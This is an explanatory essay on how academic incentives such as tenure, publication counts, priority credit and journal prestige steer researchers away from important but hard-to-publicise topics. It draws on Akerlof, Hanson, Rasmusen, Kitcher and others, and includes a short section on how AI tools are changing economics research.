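# Academic incentives and the neglect of research topics that are hard to publicise

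## How does an academic come to work on one topic and not another?

University researchers choose most of their own topics, but they do so while trying to publish papers, win grants, collect citations and impress the people who will decide on their next job. Together, these pressures are called academic incentives. Critics blame them for steering attention towards work that produces quick, visible results, which leaves some important topics almost untouched. *Clinical Research* (2022), a commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center, a Harvard centre for health law and bioethics, raises the opposite view as an objection to its own argument. On this view, research may work like an effective market, in which the projects that do most for the world also bring in the most funding, publications and job offers, so a researcher who looked after only her career would still end up on a worthwhile topic.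 Whether she would depends on who hands out the rewards and what they can see.

### From doctorate to tenure

An academic career starts with a doctorate, several years of research under a supervisor. Students tend to work on topics close to their supervisor's, because the data, equipment and money are already there. After the doctorate, many researchers spend a few years as postdocs, on temporary contracts in someone else's group. Then they apply for a post as assistant professor. In the United States, those who succeed join the "tenure track", a fixed period of probation after which they either get tenure, a permanent post, or have to leave.

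The length of that probation goes back to the *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* (1940), an agreement between the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and an association of colleges. It caps probation at seven years and calls for a year's notice to anyone who is not kept on, so the university must decide by the end of the sixth year, which is why the "tenure clock" runs for six years. According to the AAUP, tenure is meant to protect freedom in teaching and research and to provide enough economic security to attract able people. Formally, a researcher on probation has the same academic freedom as her tenured colleagues, but she has at most six years to earn tenure.

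About 32 percent of faculty members at US colleges and universities held full-time tenured or tenure-track posts in autumn 2023, down from about 53 percent in 1987 (Colby, *Data Snapshot*, 2025). Evolutionary biologists hired to permanent posts at the CNRS, the French national research organisation, had published an average of 12.5 papers if they were hired in 2005 and 22 if they were hired in 2013. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, cite these figures as a sign of intense competition, though they note that papers in general now have more authors, which raises everyone's count.

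Other academics judge a researcher's work at nearly every step. In peer review, referees from the same field, usually unpaid, read a paper and advise the journal editor whether to accept it. Hiring committees compare publication lists and letters of recommendation, grant panels rank proposals, and universities ask outside experts for their opinion on tenure cases. Most of these judges know one field well and have little time. They look for familiar signs of good work, and a journal may reject a paper on a new subject, or one that uses an unfamiliar method, with a suggestion that it would suit another journal better.

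Tenure and promotion committees also count publications. Trueblood, Allison and colleagues (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, trace this practice to 1830, when the mathematician Charles Babbage, who thought the award of medals too subjective, proposed that the Royal Society of London publish the number of papers each member had contributed. By the middle of the century, candidates for elected positions in the Society were submitting lists of publications, whereas their predecessors had described what they had added to knowledge. Today the main factors in tenure and promotion are publications, grants and citations (references to a paper in other papers, a high number of which is treated as a sign of influence). A good publication record helps to win grants, which pay for the research behind the next publications. Committees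 rely on these counts because judging a paper's quality directly takes time and often expertise in the area.

Written promotion criteria partly support this. *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025) covers 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries. Of these, 97 percent mention research output and 79 percent mention grant funding. About 62 percent mention the number of publications, while only 28 percent mention the quality of publications by any standard other than a metric. Only 20 percent mention work across disciplines, but 53 percent mention societal impact. The policies don't show how heavily committees weigh each criterion, and committees hiring for a first job may weigh them differently.

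### Credit and being first

Papers, grants and posts all carry credit, the recognition that a researcher gets for a result. In 1957 the sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of how credit works. He wanted to know why scientists, many of them otherwise modest, quarrel so bitterly over who discovered something first, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus. He argued that a scientific discovery is an odd form of property. It is of use to science only once the discoverer publishes it, and from then on anyone may use it, so the discoverer keeps only other people's acknowledgement that the discovery was hers. That acknowledgement goes to whoever is first, and someone who independently reaches the same result even a month later gets little or nothing.

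A researcher who works on a popular question risks a rival finishing before her. If she chooses a topic nobody else is working on, she can easily be first, but being first benefits her only if other people care about the answer and cite it, and possibly nobody will.

Merton later added that credit goes disproportionately to those who already have a name. When a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, readers tend to remember the famous one. Nobel laureates, who benefited from this pattern, described it themselves, sometimes with embarrassment. Prestige, a person's or an institution's standing among academics, therefore helps determine which topics get attention. A well-known professor can make an odd question respectable in a way that a postdoc can't.

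### Neglect, and topics that are hard to publicise

Academics generally take up a topic when it is doable, important, interesting, publishable and fundable. A researcher can largely judge importance and interest for herself. Whether a topic is publishable or fundable depends on referees and funding panels, who can reject a topic she finds important and fascinating.

A topic is neglected when it receives less research attention than its importance and tractability would justify, so that more work on it would do more good than the same work elsewhere. Tractability means how much progress an extra unit of research effort would bring. A small number of publications doesn't prove neglect, because the topic may be unimportant or intractable. For example, hardly anyone works on predicting earthquakes to the day, which is reasonable if earthquakes have no usable warning signs.

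One possible reason academics neglect a topic is that it is hard to publicise, meaning difficult to turn into work that journals, colleagues, funders or the public will notice and reward. This can happen in at least four ways. One is that no journal will take the work, perhaps because it falls between two fields or because editors do not want that kind of result. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, for example, until recently rejected failed attempts to repeat studies it had published.

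A topic may also lack any agreed standard for telling good work from bad. In much of machine learning a new method either beats the previous best score on a shared test or it does not, and a stranger can check. Where no such test exists, a referee has to sit down and think hard about each paper, and a funder has the same trouble with each proposal. The researcher suffers too, because she cannot easily tell whether she is making progress. A missing standard therefore hurts a topic on three points of the checklist, doable, publishable and fundable. (The economist George Akerlof makes a related complaint about his own profession, which in his view favours whatever it can treat precisely.)

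Embarrassment is another obstacle. Colleagues may doubt the judgement of a physicist who studies reports of flying saucers, even if her work is careful. Other results cannot be made public. A microbiologist who discovers how to make a virus spread more easily has good reasons not to publish the details, and military or commercial secrecy may prevent other researchers from publishing. Their findings may be valuable to the few people who see them, but a hiring committee cannot read them when it assesses the researcher.

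### A choice between two topics

Suppose Ines, a hydrologist, has just started as an assistant professor with a six-year tenure clock. Her file goes to outside experts at the start of the sixth year, so she has five years to fill it. Her department has no written minimum, but everyone knows that people with fewer than six papers do not get tenure.

She could work on flood forecasts for rivers with long records of measurements. She used these data in her doctoral work, and referees know what an improvement looks like. She expects to write two papers a year and publish four out of five, which would give her eight publications in five years.

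She could instead work on floods in rivers that nobody measures. She believes that a paper on these would do four times as much good, because the people who live beside them have no forecasts. But she would need two years to learn new methods and gather data, and she would write no papers in that time. In the remaining three years she would write six papers, but she expects to publish only three of them, because referees disagree about how to test a forecast without measurements.

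She estimates that studying the unmeasured rivers would do more good than studying the measured ones, by twelve to eight. But the measured rivers are much better for her career. If each paper's chance of publication is independent of the others, she has about a 97 percent chance of reaching six publications on the measured rivers. On the unmeasured rivers she has a one in 64 chance, because every paper would have to be published.

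She cannot easily compromise either. Two years on the safe topic and three on the other would give her about four papers, because preparation would still take two of those three years. If somebody gave her the data and methods for the second topic on the first day, she could expect five papers from working on it alone. If referees instead agreed on a standard and accepted four in five papers, she could expect just under five. The second topic would yield as many papers as the first only with both changes.

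Ines might reasonably plan to wait for tenure and then switch. Many researchers do something similar. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines for five years on either side of tenure. Their output typically climbed steeply during probation and peaked in the year before tenure. In the five years afterwards, about two-thirds took up at least one new topic, and nearly all kept working on at least one old one. Their work drew on more unusual combinations of earlier research, but a smaller share of it was among the 5 percent most cited. Comparable researchers who had gone to Europe or to government laboratories showed no such break in output.

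That fits the idea that the tenure clock discourages risky research, but doesn't prove it. The shift towards novelty was gradual, with no obvious jump at tenure, so experience may explain part of it. The sample also includes only people who got tenure, so it leaves out anyone who spent the six years studying unmeasured rivers and was then denied it.

### Selection without scheming

Ines chose by calculation, but incentives can shape a field even if no one in it calculates. Smaldino and McElreath explain how with an analogy to giraffes. Giraffes' necks grew longer because longer-necked animals got more food and left more offspring, not because individual animals stretched their necks. Likewise, researchers whose habits happen to yield many papers get the academic posts, and students learn their habits from the people in those posts. Selection requires only that habits vary, affect who succeeds,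 and get passed on.

They tested the logic of their argument about sloppy methods in a simulation of 100 laboratories. One new hypothesis in ten is true, and a laboratory can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. Each laboratory has a level of effort *e*, from 1 to 100, which stands for rigour. More effort slows the work down, so the chance of starting a study in any round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. More effort also makes false positives less likely. If *W* is the chance of detecting a true effect, the chance of wrongly confirming a false one is *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). After each round, one old laboratory closes, and the most successful of ten others chosen at random founds a new one, which inherits its parent's habits with an occasional small change.

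All laboratories begin at effort 75 and detect 80 percent of true effects. By the model's formulas, such a laboratory publishes about one new finding every thirteen rounds, and 36 percent of its findings are false. A laboratory with the same power of detection but minimum effort publishes nearly nine times as many, about two every three rounds, and 88 percent of them are false. The low-effort laboratory has far more descendants, and average effort fell in the simulations, although no laboratory in the model cheats or is designed to. Replication slowed the decline but did not stop it, even though a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times what a new finding earned.

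A simulation can show that an explanation is consistent but not that it is correct, so Smaldino and McElreath also looked for evidence in real science. They examined statistical power, a study's chance of detecting an effect that exists. Across 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011, average power to detect small effects was 0.24 and showed no sign of rising, despite decades of complaints from statisticians. They call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, replied with a model in which laboratories can also work on theory, which takes effort but lets them pick hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Better science can then survive the pressure to publish, so the effect of that pressure depends on what else a laboratory can do to get ahead.

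The same reasoning applies to topics as well as methods. If Ines studies the unmeasured rivers because she thinks she should, and loses her post, she trains no doctoral students. A colleague who studies the measured rivers trains five, and they learn to see those rivers as the normal subject of hydrology.

Selection may not always favour the safe choice. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) applies a similar model to risky and cautious research and finds that competition alone favours risk, because the few researchers whose gambles succeed do extremely well and then found most of the new laboratories. Risky work remained competitive even when its expected payoff was 0.5, compared with 0.8 for cautious work. The paper suggests that real fields may drift towards caution anyway because a laboratory can hand a safe, working programme on to its students, who can expect much the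 same success with it, while a laboratory that succeeded through a lucky gamble has less to pass on.

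## Why would a profession reward precise work over important work?

The models of selection take a field's rewards as given. In practice, referees, editors and tenure committees set those rewards. They could reward something else, and most would say they want important work. George Akerlof, who shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics, has tried to explain why his own profession still rewards precision too much. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), he argues that economics rewards "hard" work and penalises "soft" work, so economists ignore important problems that are difficult to approach in a hard way.

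### Hardness and Importance

Akerlof describes every possible topic by its importance, which is how much the answer would matter, and its hardness, which is how precisely a researcher can treat it, for example with a formal model or a clean statistical test. He means hard as in "hard science", so a difficult topic can still be soft. Why a particular war broke out is a difficult question, but it is soft because historians have no agreed test for the answer. Whether higher bus fares reduce the number of passengers is a hard question because researchers can test it statistically, even though it isn't especially difficult.

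A sensible researcher drops any topic that is both softer and less important than another she could choose. The remaining topics form a frontier, along which she can get more Hardness only by giving up some Importance. Society values both, since a vague answer to a vital question may be useless, and some point on the frontier is best for it. But the researcher picks the topic that is best for her, given what her profession rewards. If the profession gives Hardness more weight than society would, she chooses a topic that is harder and less important than the one that is best for society.

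An example with invented numbers illustrates how much society might lose from this. Let the frontier consist of all topics whose Hardness *H* and Importance *I* satisfy *H*² + *I*² = 100, and let society value a topic at 3*H* + 4*I*. The best topic then has *H* = 6 and *I* = 8, and is worth 50. If the profession swaps the weights and rewards 4*H* + 3*I*, the researcher chooses *H* = 8 and *I* = 6, which is worth 48 to society. The loss is small because, near the best point, the extra Hardness almost makes up for the lost Importance. If the profession has a stronger bias and rewards 24*H* + 7*I*, she chooses *H* = 9.6 and *I* = 2.8, which is worth only 40 to society. The model therefore gives the direction of the error, but how much the error matters depends on how biased the profession is.

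The idea of two dimensions comes from another economist, Glenn Ellison, who wanted to explain why economics papers had grown longer and why journals demanded more and more revisions. In a 2002 article he gave each paper a q-quality, the clarity and importance of its main ideas, and an r-quality, its craftsmanship and polish. Extra robustness checks and a longer discussion of earlier work add to r-quality. In his model, referees learn how much weight to give each quality from how journals treat their own papers and from what editors decide about the papers they review. Ellison then supposed that referees slightly overrate their own work. When a journal demands many changes to one of their papers that they think is excellent, they conclude that the standard for polish must be higher than they had thought. They then apply that standard to the papers they review, so the field gradually gives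 more weight to r-quality without anyone intending it.

An author can add polish to almost any paper, but Hardness depends largely on the topic, so Akerlof's version is more relevant to what people choose to study. For Ines, the hydrologist choosing between two kinds of river, the measured rivers are the harder topic in Akerlof's sense, and the unmeasured rivers are the more important one.

### Where the bias might come from

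Akerlof argues that pride is one cause. Scholars commonly rank the sciences with physics near the top and the social sciences near the bottom. Economists think of themselves as more rigorous than sociologists or anthropologists, and imprecise work puts that standing at risk.

A second cause is that academics evaluating each other find it easier to agree that a proof is correct than that a question matters. Suppose three people judge each candidate for a job, and each recognises precise work with probability 0.9 but important work with probability only 0.6. If they judge independently, all three will recognise the merit of a candidate with precise work 73 percent of the time (0.9³), and that of a candidate with important work 22 percent of the time (0.6³). A committee that requires unanimity would therefore approve the first candidate more than three times as often, even if every member valued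 precision and importance equally. Under majority rule, the gap would be smaller, at 97 percent against 65. Tenure decisions are usually closer to unanimity, because a case has to get past a department, outside experts and senior administrators, and any of them can block it.

The committee may be behaving sensibly. If its members cannot tell which work is important, giving their guesses much weight would be a gamble. The harm comes from how researchers respond. Akerlof (2017), in *Sins of Omission*, a set of slides for a lecture in Edinburgh, describes this as a multi-tasking problem, a term from the economics of pay. When a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them, paying for those parts draws effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores may get better scores and less of everything the tests leave out. Similarly, a definition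 of economics that admits only simple models and statistical analysis steers economists towards problems that are easy to pursue with those tools.

Akerlof's remaining cause is career choice. A profession that rewards Hardness attracts people who like work that is Hard in his sense and puts off people who don't. These biased rewards lead the profession to value Hardness for its own sake, and its members then make the rewards even more biased.

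Akerlof had explored a similar loop with Pascal Michaillat in a 2017 paper about promotion. In their model, tenured scientists favour candidates who share their beliefs. A false theory can then survive indefinitely unless the evidence against it is strong enough to overcome the favouritism. Akerlof suggests in his slides that methods persist for a similar reason, with researchers converging on a rule of "Do-What-I-Do".

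### What economists leave out

A bias towards precise work hurts new ideas because nobody has yet worked out how to state or test them precisely. Supporters of an old theory have had decades to refine its assumptions, so a newer rival can look vague even when it is closer to the truth. The bias also encourages specialisation, because a researcher can be precise more easily in a narrow field, where she can master all the data and the referees agree on what good work looks like. Referees for a question that spans three fields may agree on very little.

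Akerlof's best-known example is the financial crisis of 2008, which most economists failed to predict. Following the economist Raghuram Rajan, he attributes this partly to the warning signs being spread across finance, real estate and macroeconomics, which different specialists study. Theory was not much help either. Akerlof cites Ricardo Caballero, who divides macroeconomics into a core and a periphery. The core is a standard model of the whole economy, built on simple assumptions about how people choose. Work on the periphery usually changes one of those assumptions at a time and leaves out everything else that might complicate the result, but the crisis came from several things going wrong together.

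Statistics would not have been enough either. The danger lay in a few very large financial firms whose failure could force asset sales at collapsing prices. Such failures are rare, so there is little data on them, and managers who take reckless risks have good reason to hide those risks. Someone would have had to work more like a detective and ask which firms were hiding losses or gambling to save themselves. Akerlof thinks economists had little incentive to do this.

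The profession's response to the crash is better evidence of neglect than its failure to predict it, because crashes may be unpredictable however hard people study them. Econbrowser's *Required Reading on the History of (Macro)economic Thought* (2020) describes the stability of the financial system as quite possibly the most vibrant research frontier in economics since 2008. It also says finance economists had done useful earlier work, which the rest of the profession was late to acknowledge. So people could make progress on the topic before the crash, but few macroeconomists tried. In terms of the committee example, the crash may have raised each judge's chance of seeing the topic's importance from 0.6 to nearly 1. But it also made the topic harder in Akerlof's sense by giving researchers a major new case, and either change could explain the surge of interest.

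The economist Oliver Williamson studied why firms do some things themselves and buy others from outside. In *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*, on her blog Knowledge Problem, the economist Lynne Kiesling writes that economists eagerly tested his ideas about contracts and procurement, which leave traces in data. They did much less with his questions about authority inside organisations or how firms settle internal disputes. Kiesling thinks these questions were just as rigorous, but they did not suit large datasets and narrow tests. Akerlof makes a similar complaint about the study of motives. Sociologists who live among the people they study can discover the stories those people tell themselves when they make decisions, while economists mostly assume that people maximise profit or their own satisfaction.

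### The rejection of "Lemons"

Akerlof had trouble with journals long before he had a theory about it. In 1966–67, as a new assistant professor at Berkeley, he wrote "The Market for 'Lemons'". The seller of a used car knows whether it is bad (a "lemon"), but the buyer doesn't. Buyers will therefore pay only what an average car is worth, so the owners of good cars keep them. That lowers the average, so buyers offer even less, and in the extreme case nobody trades. The same reasoning applies to insurance and loans, and the paper later won him his Nobel prize.

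Akerlof (2003) recalls in *Writing the “The Market for ‘Lemons’”* that the *American Economic Review* rejected his “Lemons” paper because the journal did not publish papers on such trivial subjects. The *Review of Economic Studies* rejected it for the same reason. The *Journal of Political Economy* sent two careful reports explaining why the paper was wrong. One objection was that economics would be different if the paper were right. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* then accepted the paper and published it in 1970.

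The story fits Akerlof's claim about new ideas better than his claim about Hardness. His first draft used a style of proof from topology, a branch of pure mathematics, and a colleague warned him that economists would not like it. He rewrote the argument in terms of ordinary supply and demand, which made the paper more familiar to economists but not necessarily more precise. In 2003 he blamed the profession's narrow focus on prices. He said that when he wrote the paper, economists felt that the problem of who knows what lay outside their method. He also thought the paper was less of a break with existing work than it might seem.

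"The Market for 'Lemons'" was published on George Akerlof's fourth attempt, and by 1973 he was surprised to find enthusiastic readers in England. If every journal had refused it, few people would have heard about the rejections. Famous rejections therefore can't show how often good papers are never published.

### Five journals

All four journals in that story belong to what economists call the "top five", along with *Econometrica*. To measure how much these journals matter for a career, Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, traced the job histories of economists hired on the tenure track by the top 35 US departments. They compared people with similar numbers of publications elsewhere. By their estimates, one article in the top five went with a 90 percent higher rate of getting tenure, two with a 260 percent higher rate, and three with a 370 percent higher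 rate. The rate is roughly the chance of getting tenure in a given year for someone who doesn't yet have it, so it can more than double. Young economists who answered their survey also believed that the top five counted heavily.

Heckman and Moktan found that a substantial share of influential publications had appeared outside the top five journals, so a committee that looks only at those journals will miss good work. Departments could still argue that top-five papers are better. Comparing people with equally long lists of other publications doesn't rule that out, since the quality of the papers may differ. Heckman and Moktan conclude that relying on the top five encourages careerism over creativity.

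This explains why any preference the editors of the five journals had would spread through the whole profession, though it doesn't prove that they prefer precision to importance. Three judges who disagree about whether a paper is important can still agree on whether it appeared in *Econometrica*, so counting such articles lets them reach a verdict without judging importance themselves. That leaves the judgement to a handful of editors and referees, who find importance just as difficult to judge. An assistant professor with six years to get tenure therefore has good reason to study what those editors like.

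### Prestige and its cities

In Akerlof's account, judges value importance but give it too little weight. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks they barely consider it. In *Robin Hanson on Serious Futurism*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, he says that academic institutions work mainly as a way to label people as impressive. Other people want to hire and be seen with those who have the label. Researchers can show their ability by carrying out a difficult standard procedure, but a topic that is merely important may not give them that chance.

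In *Academia's Abstraction Failure*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines all possible abstract topics as a landscape in which academics live in a few crowded cities, with almost nobody in the countryside between them. The cities form where prestigious methods apply, because academics mostly judge research by its potential for prestige. Researchers also gather where others will cite them. Someone who finds something valuable in the countryside will probably have no journal to publish it, no programme to fund it and no department that hires people who know about it. The few academics with enough prestige to get a hearing anyway usually have more rewarding things to do.

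His own example of academics taking up a topic they had avoided is the search for aliens, which had always fascinated the public. Some academics eventually began scanning the sky with large radio telescopes, which required complicated signal processing that other scientists already respected. This method set them apart from everyone else who talked about aliens, but it also meant that they did not study any question about aliens that a radio telescope could not address.

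The evidence for the general claim is weak. Hanson writes that only about 2 percent of academics could explain coherently why their research is nearly the most cost-effective available, but that figure comes from a Twitter poll whose respondents did not have to be academics. When a reader of Overcoming Bias pointed this out, Hanson replied that he knew of no more relevant evidence. He later cited other polls that asked what best explains which projects academics pick. About 7 percent of respondents chose the aims he cares about, which are answering questions and helping people outside academia. Another reader objected that the polls measure only the opinions of Hanson's followers, many of whom are not researchers.

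Even taken at face value, the later polls don't quite support him. About 62 percent of respondents thought that academics choose projects mainly to build on earlier work and skills, and only 32 percent thought they mainly follow fashion. Academics who stick with what they know may be avoiding the effort of learning something new, whatever they think about prestige.

Readers also raised two more substantial objections. The first is that founding a new field can bring great prestige, as it did for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with game theory, which developed in a gap between mathematics and economics. (Von Neumann was already famous by then, so the case doesn't show whether an unknown researcher could do the same.) The second is that many methods are prestigious because they work. Without experiments, statistics or proofs, even very clever people tend to find reasons for what they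 already believed, and many alternative medicines seemed convincing until somebody tested them in a trial. If so, academics may cluster around certain methods partly because they can learn something by using them.

### What does an editor want?

Akerlof and Hanson both need to explain why editors, who surely want to publish important papers, would accept precise and trivial ones instead. The economist Eric Rasmusen addressed this question in a blog post, *Hardness versus Importance in Economics* (2020), which he wrote before he had finished reading Akerlof's article. He thinks economists' envy of physics is long past, so he sets aside Akerlof's point about pride. He also thinks Hardness mixes precision, which he considers good, with difficulty, which he considers purely bad. In his view, a good model should be as simple as its point allows, and he asks why editors reward difficulty.

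Rasmusen argues that professors spend their lives judging people. A professor reads a student's essay to learn how clever the student is and how hard he has worked, not because she needs the essay. Professors carry this habit into hiring, where supervisors advise students to put their fanciest techniques into the paper they show employers. They also carry it into editing. Rasmusen imagines an author who does in two pages of simple algebra what took other economists twenty pages of advanced mathematics. The editor sees that the result is important and a joy to read, but feels that the author hasn't worked hard enough to earn a place in a leading journal.

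Editors also have to worry about blame. If an editor publishes a simple paper on a big question and it turns out to be silly, everyone can see that and remembers who accepted it. Few people get past the second page of a difficult paper that turns out to be worthless, and those who do will at least credit the author with hard work. Rasmusen thinks that a journal should accept a paper with a 90 percent chance of being fatally flawed if it has a 10 percent chance of becoming a classic, since most papers have no influence anyway. But an editor who printed ten such papers could expect one classic and nine embarrassments. She already has a good reputation, and choosing safer papers keeps other people from finding out whether her judgement deserves it.

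This account conflicts with parts of both theories. Akerlof's committee prefers precise work because its members can agree about it, so a short and simple proof should do as well as a long and difficult one. Rasmusen expects the simple proof to do worse. Here he is closer to Hanson, who thinks a method is valued because few people can master it. But Rasmusen's editor wants important papers and fears choosing badly, while Hanson's academics care very little about importance. This difference affects how editors would respond to Akerlof's remedy, which is for journals and promotion committees to tolerate a much wider range of work. A frightened editor might welcome that because it would mean less blame, but an editor who cared only about prestige would have no reason to change.

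By Akerlof's account of the rejection letters, the editors who turned down "Lemons" were complaining about its subject. Rasmusen's explanation could also apply, though. The paper was short, with fairly simple mathematics, and perhaps "trivial" was partly a comment on how little effort it seemed to have taken.

Rasmusen offers all this as speculation. He says the way to test it would be to interview editors, and that some editors may be so sure of themselves that they enjoy taking risks. One of his own experiences is evidence against the idea that economists simply prefer difficult work. He and a geometer wrote a highly mathematical paper that even the *Journal of Mathematical Economics* rejected. It eventually appeared in a mathematics journal, the *Journal of Convex Analysis*. He accepts that economists may have thought the paper too unimportant to publish despite its difficulty.

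### When technical work becomes cheap

A difficult technique can show talent only while few people can use it. In April 2026 the MIT econometrician Isaiah Andrews told his doctoral students that an AI model was already substantially better than he was at proofs in convex analysis, the subject of Rasmusen's rejected paper. In *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, Andrews (2026) writes that if AI became excellent at coding, writing and proofs but remained poor at taste, judgement and the choice of problems, economists would gain most from developing good taste and learning to pick problems well. Irwin (2026) reported in *AI economic research is getting really good* that by October AI could do much of the work economists produce.

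Kiesling expects AI to change what the profession admires. Once almost anyone can produce competent code and a standard statistical analysis, she argues, these skills no longer distinguish good scholars, and the ability to decide what is worth studying becomes relatively scarce. AI also makes it easier to work through contracts, archives and meeting transcripts, which could help economists study questions about organisations that they left alone because the evidence was too messy.

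Some evidence suggests that the human advantage now lies in choosing questions. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in *The Economist* on a project that produces economics papers with AI agents. One comparison found that the project's papers differed from published ones mostly in ideas and much less in execution. But the AI papers still seem to contain more errors. An automated check of 1,000 of them found at least one severe error in 842, whereas a check of 100 papers accepted by the top five journals found a grave error in about one in ten. The two checks used different methods, so the gap is only a rough guide. For now, an economist who can tell whether an AI's analysis is correct has a technical skill worth showing.

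It is unclear whether committees will start to reward importance. Kiesling and Andrews reason about what ought to become valuable, but neither offers data on whom departments hire or promote. Andrews reminds his students that standards for jobs and tenure depend on what everybody else can do. If all candidates can produce more technical work, a department may demand more of it.

In *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) reports that by the summer of 2026, between 25 and 50 percent of economics working papers showed signs of AI writing. The number of papers had grown unevenly, and submissions had risen less dramatically. In a later lecture, *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divides intellectual work into producing something, verifying that it is correct and judging whether it was what anyone wanted. AI has made production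 much easier. If it brings editors and committees more papers to verify and judge, they will have less time for each and more reason to rely on the journal's name.

The political scientist Kevin Munger hopes that academics will use the time AI saves them to read more instead of producing more papers. In *Saving Academics from Themselves*, he reports that many of his colleagues privately admit to reading almost nothing, because reading doesn't count towards tenure and writing papers does. If wider reading raised each committee member's chance of recognising important work from 0.6 to 0.8, all three members would recognise it in 51 percent of cases instead of 22.

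## Why do researchers crowd onto the same topics?

Even if every committee immediately recognised important work, researchers could still crowd onto a topic, meaning that more of them work on it than would be best for the field as a whole. The value of one more researcher depends on how many already work on the topic. Someone who might add almost nothing as the hundredth researcher on a vital question might settle a less important one that nobody else is studying. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens have argued that ambition can prevent crowding, although it sounds like a natural cause of it.

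### Chemists who want a prize

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or guess at the structure and build models of it. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. If each chemist picks the method most likely to lead her to the truth, they all choose crystallography. If crystallography then fails for this molecule, nobody finds the structure.

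Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that if a method works, everyone using it has the same chance of winning. A chemist who uses crystallography has many rivals, so she may have a better chance with the less promising method, which fewer people use.

Kitcher's simplest formula for the chance that a method works is *p*(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ), where *n* is the number of people using the method, *p* is its chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. To keep the algebra simple, he assumes that at most one method can work. In an example with 100 chemists seeking a molecule's structure, *k* is 0.1 and *p* is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building. If all of them use crystallography, they have a 60 percent chance of success. The best split, with 53 on crystallography and 47 on models, raises this to 89.4 percent. Chemists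 who want only the prize keep switching methods until nobody can gain by it, which leaves 68 on crystallography and 32 on models. Their chance of success is 88.7 percent, almost as good as the best split.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens applies similar reasoning to the rule Merton had described, under which whoever is first gets all the credit. He argues that the rule suits science because a second discovery of the same thing usually adds little for society. Under this rule, as Schneider and Rubin summarise in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, a researcher weighs the odds that a line of research will succeed against the odds that she will be the one who succeeds if it does. More researchers therefore join the promising line, but some go elsewhere.

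Kitcher thinks stubbornness and personal loyalty can have the same effect as ambition. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could be strong enough to move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept working on continental drift anyway. That may have been unreasonable given the evidence at the time, but Kitcher thinks it was better for geology than if everyone had given up.

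### Nobody wants to move alone

Some methods achieve little until enough people use them. Kitcher therefore tries a second formula, in which a method's chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as more people use it. His example has the same 100 chemists and the same values of *p*, but each method now needs 30 people to reach its full potential. If everyone uses crystallography, each chemist has a 0.6 percent chance of winning the prize. A chemist who left to build models by herself would have a 0.1 percent chance, so nobody leaves. If 30 did, the community's chance of success would rise from 60 to 90 percent.

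If eight chemists left together, each would have a slightly better chance than before, at 0.66 percent, and others would then gain by following them. Kitcher suggests that powerful laboratory directors can help, because when a director changes methods, the graduate students have to change too. Someone considering a neglected topic may be in the same position. She may be right that she would get nowhere alone, though she would willingly join if enough others were already working on it.

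These models also assume that researchers know a lot about each other. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested that assumption by simulating 500 scientists who choose between an easier and a harder project. The projects offer equal rewards and have the same maximum chance of success, but the harder one needs more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist's reward depends on how much she adds to her project's chance of success. When the scientists could see what everyone else was doing, they divided themselves well between the projects, as Strevens predicts.

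Muldoon and Weisberg then placed the scientists at random on a surface of 35 by 35 units and let them see only colleagues within a certain distance. When scientists could see 12 units or less, most worked on the easier project, and when they could see less than 7, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who sees only a few of the people on the easier project overestimates how much she would add to it. Muldoon and Weisberg argue that giving all the credit to the winner would make this worse.

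In another set of runs, the scientists could all see one another but disagreed about how difficult the projects were. Up to 12 percent of the 500 scientists ended up on the wrong project, nearly always the easier one. When there were only 50 scientists, however, too many chose the harder project. Ignorance doesn't always lead scientists to the easier project, but it seems likely to in large fields.

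Schneider and Rubin think credit for a discovery goes to whoever other researchers first associate with it, who may not be the person who made it first. James Sakoda published computational models of segregation before Thomas Schelling did, and Schelling's model is a special case of one of them. But Schelling then wrote a book that reached a much wider audience. The model is now named after him, and it helped him win a Nobel prize. So a little-known researcher who takes up a neglected topic can't count on getting the credit if the topic later becomes popular.

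Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that the case for the priority rule depends on published findings being replicable, but that the rule discourages researchers from replicating them. Even if the rule spreads researchers well across new questions, it may leave replication neglected.

### Two researchers and two projects

Ambitious researchers can crowd onto the same topics even when they know what everyone else is working on. In 2011 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren published a model in which researchers choose among projects of different importance and difficulty, and those who succeed at the same project share the credit equally.

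Suppose two researchers each choose between two projects, and anyone who tries a project is certain to succeed. Project A is worth 10 to society and project B is worth 4, and the field gives each project as much credit as it is worth. If both researchers choose A, they split the credit and get 5 each. Either would get only 4 by switching to B, so both stay on A. Society gets 10, but it would get 14 if one of them worked on B.

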